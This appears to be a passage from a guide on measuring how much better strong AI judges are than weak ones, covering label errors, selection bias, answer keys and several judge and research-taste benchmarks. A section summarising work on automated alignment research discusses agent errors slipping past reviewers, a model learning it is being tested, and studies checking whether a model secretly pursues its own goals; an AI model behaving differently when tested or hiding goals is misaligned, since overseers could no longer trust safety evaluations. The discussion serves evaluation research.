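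| Hard | 120 | 53% | 51% | 11 | 9 | 1.7 |

The item response curve predicts this pattern. The easy and hard questions make up 65% of the set but contribute only 1 point of the 7.5-point gap. If these rates held, about 55 new middling questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap, compared with about 210 from the original mixture. The 18.6-point gap would apply only to middling questions, so estimating the gap for the full mixture requires weighting each group's gap by its share of the questions.

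Labels need the same scrutiny on the 15 questions that only the weak judge got right as on the 45 that only the strong judge got right. The 15 look more suspicious, but checking them alone can only widen the gap. If five of them have wrong labels, the correction turns them into wins for the strong judge, and the gap grows to 10 points. Correcting five wrong labels among the 45 instead would shrink it to 5 points. Wrong labels among the other 340 questions don't affect the gap, but they do affect both judges' scores. If 40 of the 80 questions that both judges "missed" had wrong labels, correcting them would raise both scores by 10 points.

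### Keeping only the disagreements

A researcher might want to drop the 340 questions that contributed nothing to the gap. On the remaining 60, the strong judge scores 75% and the weak judge 25%, a gap of 50 points. The gap is larger only because the strong judge's net lead of 30 questions is now divided by 60 instead of 400, not because the judges have changed. The weak judge also appears worse than a coin toss, although it was right on more than two-thirds of the original set.

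Keeping only the questions that only the strong judge got right is worse still, because it can create a gap from luck alone. Suppose two judges each have a 70% chance of being right on every question, and their errors are independent. In a set of 400 questions, only the first judge will be right on about 84. On a benchmark made from those 84, the first judge scores 100% and the second scores zero. If both judge the 84 questions again, each should score about 70%. However, some judges give the same verdict every time, so they would reproduce the false gap exactly, and exposing it would require fresh questions.

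Benchmark makers run a similar risk when they collect questions that a particular model has failed. If that model later serves as the weak judge, its score will be too low, because the benchmark includes some questions it failed only by bad luck.

Researchers can still learn from the disagreements. If the strong judge wins mostly on proofs that omit a case, researchers can collect new proofs of that kind and test both judges on them. The gap on the new proofs is the one to report, and it will often be smaller than the gap in the first trial.

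### Using the strong judge's verdicts as the key

If the strong judge's verdicts on the 400 questions serve as the answer key, the strong judge scores 100% and the weak judge, which agrees with it on 340 questions, scores 85%. The measured gap is 15 points, twice the true gap. The weak judge loses credit for the 15 questions that it got right and the strong judge got wrong, and both judges get credit for the 80 questions that they both got wrong.

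A gap measured this way is just the share of questions on which the judges disagree. Two equally skilled judges who disagreed on 60 questions would also appear 15 points apart, and whichever one had written the key would score higher. Labels from other experts of the same standing avoid this problem, but they don't remove mistakes that the whole profession shares. A key that doesn't depend on opinion, such as one based on errors the researchers planted themselves, is better still.

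### Solutions with marked errors

A record of where the error is also lets researchers check whether a judge rejected an answer for the right reason. Such records are hard to find, even for retracted papers. *FLAWS* (2025) points out that retraction notices often give ambiguous reasons and may not specify the error. One group had people annotate the errors in 83 retracted papers, which gave firm labels but was expensive.

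*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long solutions. Experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or marked what was wrong with it. They also flagged which samples were unambiguous enough to use.

| Dataset | Material | Reliable samples, of total |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exam questions | 222 of 319 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Expert-level science questions | 382 of 396 |
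| Modified TheoremQA | Questions that apply theorems | 190 of 190 |
| Python650 | Arguments for and against programs | 1,266 of 1,296 |
| CELS | Law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, annotated sentence by sentence | 372 of 452 |

About 30% of the medical samples failed the check, so a researcher who skipped it would have measured the judges partly on ambiguous questions.

The models had to decide whether a solution was correct and, if not, identify the error. Another model then compared their explanation with the expert's. One part of Python650 contains only arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify the fault, so a judge who checks only the verdict would accept them all.

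The main score for the first task is F1, with correct solutions as the positive class. If half of the solutions are correct, a model that labels every solution as correct scores 0.67, so a model with an F1 of 0.7 may barely distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

When the datasets first appeared in 2025, experts still beat the best models on some of the tasks. The 2026 version adds newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and its abstract no longer mentions an expert lead, though this does not show that models have overtaken experts on any particular task. They may well have done so in mathematics, because the later Claude Opus 4.5 could tell correct proofs from broken ones almost perfectly in the proof-checking test described earlier. This is less certain for law, surgery and Lojban. Anyone who wants to use a human expert as the strong judge should first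 confirm that the expert outperforms current models on the chosen dataset.

The expert baseline also differs by type of question. For the medical questions, it is a clinician's performance. For the science and theorem questions, o3 was given the correct and flawed solutions, labeled as such, and the baseline is how often it agreed with the solution's author about where the first error was. This rate measures how clearly the error can be located, so a model that beats it has not necessarily beaten a human expert.

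Recchia and colleagues suggest using models that do badly on a dataset as judges of more capable ones. This is a sensible way to find a weak judge, as long as researchers measure the gap on samples they did not use to choose the judge.

Planting errors also has a weakness, because the original text may already contain others. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2026), GPT-5 found 64% of the inconsistencies that an expert had inserted into long documents. It also made 196 suggestions on 50 research papers, and the researchers judged 136 of them to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. If the answer key listed only the planted errors, all 136 would count as false alarms, and a weaker judge that reported only planted errors would look more precise than GPT-5.

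### Judges that go out of date

A question set that separates two judges today may not do so in a year, because the models that write the answers change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how this change affects fine-tuned judges. They fine-tuned three open models in three ways each, using answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. They trained one version of each judge on answers from older generators, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and another on answers from newer generators, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test item contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same generator, and the judge had to pick the correct one.

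| Comparison | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Judges trained on older answers: newer answers instead of older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Judging newer answers: after training on newer answers instead of older ones | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Judging older answers: after training on newer answers instead of older ones | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| All judges: questions absent from training instead of questions seen in training | −10.2 to +0.6 |

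All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones. Difficulty alone cannot explain the decline, because eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did better on those than on older answers. The newer answers might still have been harder to judge, as Zhou and colleagues found with strong generators. Training on newer answers improved every judge's performance on newer answers, with little loss on older ones.

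Singh and colleagues found that, for two of the three models, training the old judge further on newer answers worked about as well as training a new judge on them, so a developer does not always have to start again.

The last row of the table matters most for measuring a gap. The answers in those tests were always new to the judge, but judges scored up to 10 points higher when they had seen the question in training, which is more than the 7.5-point gap in the example. A trained judge could therefore match a stronger one on questions from its training but fall behind on new ones. The final trial needs new questions, with answers from the models now in use. The study did not include an untrained strong judge, so it doesn't show how much the gap between a trained judge and a strong one grows as generators improve.

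### Questions without a checkable answer

All of this assumes that somebody can eventually find out which verdict was right, which is difficult for questions such as how much an experiment proves. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria for success, so that reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a picture, which people can do even if they cannot say exactly what makes it a bus. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgment is systematically wrong.

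Their main example is deciding whether a new AI system is safe to deploy when AI agents have done much of the research. Releasing the system to see whether it causes harm would be unsafe, so researchers rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much these reveal about the real system.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes in this work could go unnoticed even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers train agents on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, which reviewers don't know to look for. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to repeat one another's mistakes.

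Shared mistakes are especially damaging when someone combines many results. In the paper's example, ten studies each provide evidence that a model is not secretly pursuing its own goals, but all ten depend on one theory of how models behave. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the probability that the model is dangerous starts at 50%, and each study's result is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds in favour of safety are 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of danger falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that, after all ten results, there is still a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the studies are worthless. The probability of danger is then

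0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

which is about a hundred times higher. A weak and a strong judge could both assess each study correctly and both arrive at 0.1%. They would show no gap on the ten separate questions or on the combined one, and both would be badly wrong on the combined one.

Expert agreement does little to protect against this kind of error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. A test that used their opinions as its answer key would have marked a sceptic as a weak judge. Later experiments corrected the mistake, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects itself this way. But they worry that the correction might come only after a dangerous AI system has been deployed.

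They argue that this could happen but don't measure how often it does. They acknowledge that many of current models' errors are fairly easy to catch. To study errors that are harder to catch, they propose two kinds of substitute task with known answers. One is a task that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, as in Cotra's sandwiching. The other is a research project completed after the model's training data ends.

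Expert judgment can be used to test judges only where experts are reliable, which excludes the errors that experts share. Project outcomes show what actually happened, but projects with a clear result are probably easier to judge than those that never reached one. A gap between strong and weak judges measured on finished projects may therefore not hold for open questions.

### Agreement with researchers

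*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used expert opinion as the answer key. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 model-written research proposals. To make the scores more reliable, four researchers read each proposal, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, one researcher's preferences matched those of researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. At that level of agreement, even a judge as good as the researchers would have been hard to tell from one that guessed.

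After discussion, agreement rose to 68% when the first researcher also reported strong confidence. The final benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. It has 92 pairs, and other researchers agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

The selection did not depend on whether models failed, so it did not create a human lead, as keeping only the pairs on which models and humans disagreed would have. It did favour pairs on which researchers had clear opinions, and the 17-point gap applies only to those pairs. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the benchmark can barely rank the models.

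Part of the gap may come from a misunderstanding rather than poor judgment. Each proposal responded to a question, and judges were told not to focus on how well it answered, but models often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Even perfect agreement with the researchers would only have shown that a model could predict their preferences, because the scores don't measure whether the preferred research would have worked.

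### Scoring research judgment by its results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead scores research judgment by what the research achieves. A model reads an AI research problem, describes an experiment, studies the result and decides what to try next. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiments, so the score depends less on the model's programming skill. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The model can see its scores on one set of data, but its final score comes from a hidden set.

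There are eight tasks, and 24 human experts worked on them under the same limits, with at least two on each task. The best human attempt at each task serves as the expert baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the models with it in two ways:

- performance multiplier = (model's score − simple baseline) / (expert's score − simple baseline)
- compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time to reach the same score

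Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the second measure, the compute multiplier, compares how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. The attempt that ended lower counts as having taken all 40 hours, and the other counts only the time it took to first reach that score. If a model matches the expert's final score after 20 hours and ends 1.5 times as far above the simple baseline as the expert, its compute multiplier is 2 and its performance multiplier is 1.5.

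Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) but a performance multiplier of only 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31). It reached a given result much faster than the experts, but its final result was not much better than theirs, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the models, because it compares a model's average over about six attempts with the best human attempt.

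The compute multiplier has a floor and a ceiling. All attempts that end below the expert's first result get the same value on that task. A model that passes the expert's best score gets credit for its speed but not for how far it exceeds that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results to the expert scale. This resembles choosing questions of medium difficulty, since each model is measured against a reference close to its own level.

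A good overall result can hide poor judgment about evidence. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 had an estimated compute multiplier of 1.72, but it rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. The experts were still better at the narrower task of judging whether a result was real.

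A further test isolates one part of this skill by having models predict the scores of 1,173 completed experiments from four of the tasks. The researchers divide each error by the typical change between earlier scores in the same attempt. The equivalents of the base-rate guesser are repeating the last score, which gives an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far, which gives 0.561. The researchers also reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that chance alone would leave an error of at least 0.211. Two forecasters who both beat the better guesser can therefore differ by at most 0.35. The best models have covered about half of the distance from 0.608 to 0.211, so the test can still separate them from stronger ones.

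Real research seldom comes with such a clear score. In a variation on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn did not tell the models how their work would be scored. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the weaker Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The stronger model was about eight times as efficient as the weaker one before the change and about nine times afterwards, so hiding the scoring method did not narrow the gap between them.

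Even in this version, the researchers could calculate a hidden score within minutes. They chose tasks that are easy to verify and did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. For the safety decisions that concern Bowkis and colleagues, the equivalent score might be available only years later or after an accident. Using TasteVal to choose a judge for those decisions means assuming that skill at interpreting quick, measurable experiments carries over to slow, ambiguous ones. Finished safety projects could provide a partial test, in which judges would see only the early evidence from each project and predict whether later experiments supported its conclusion.
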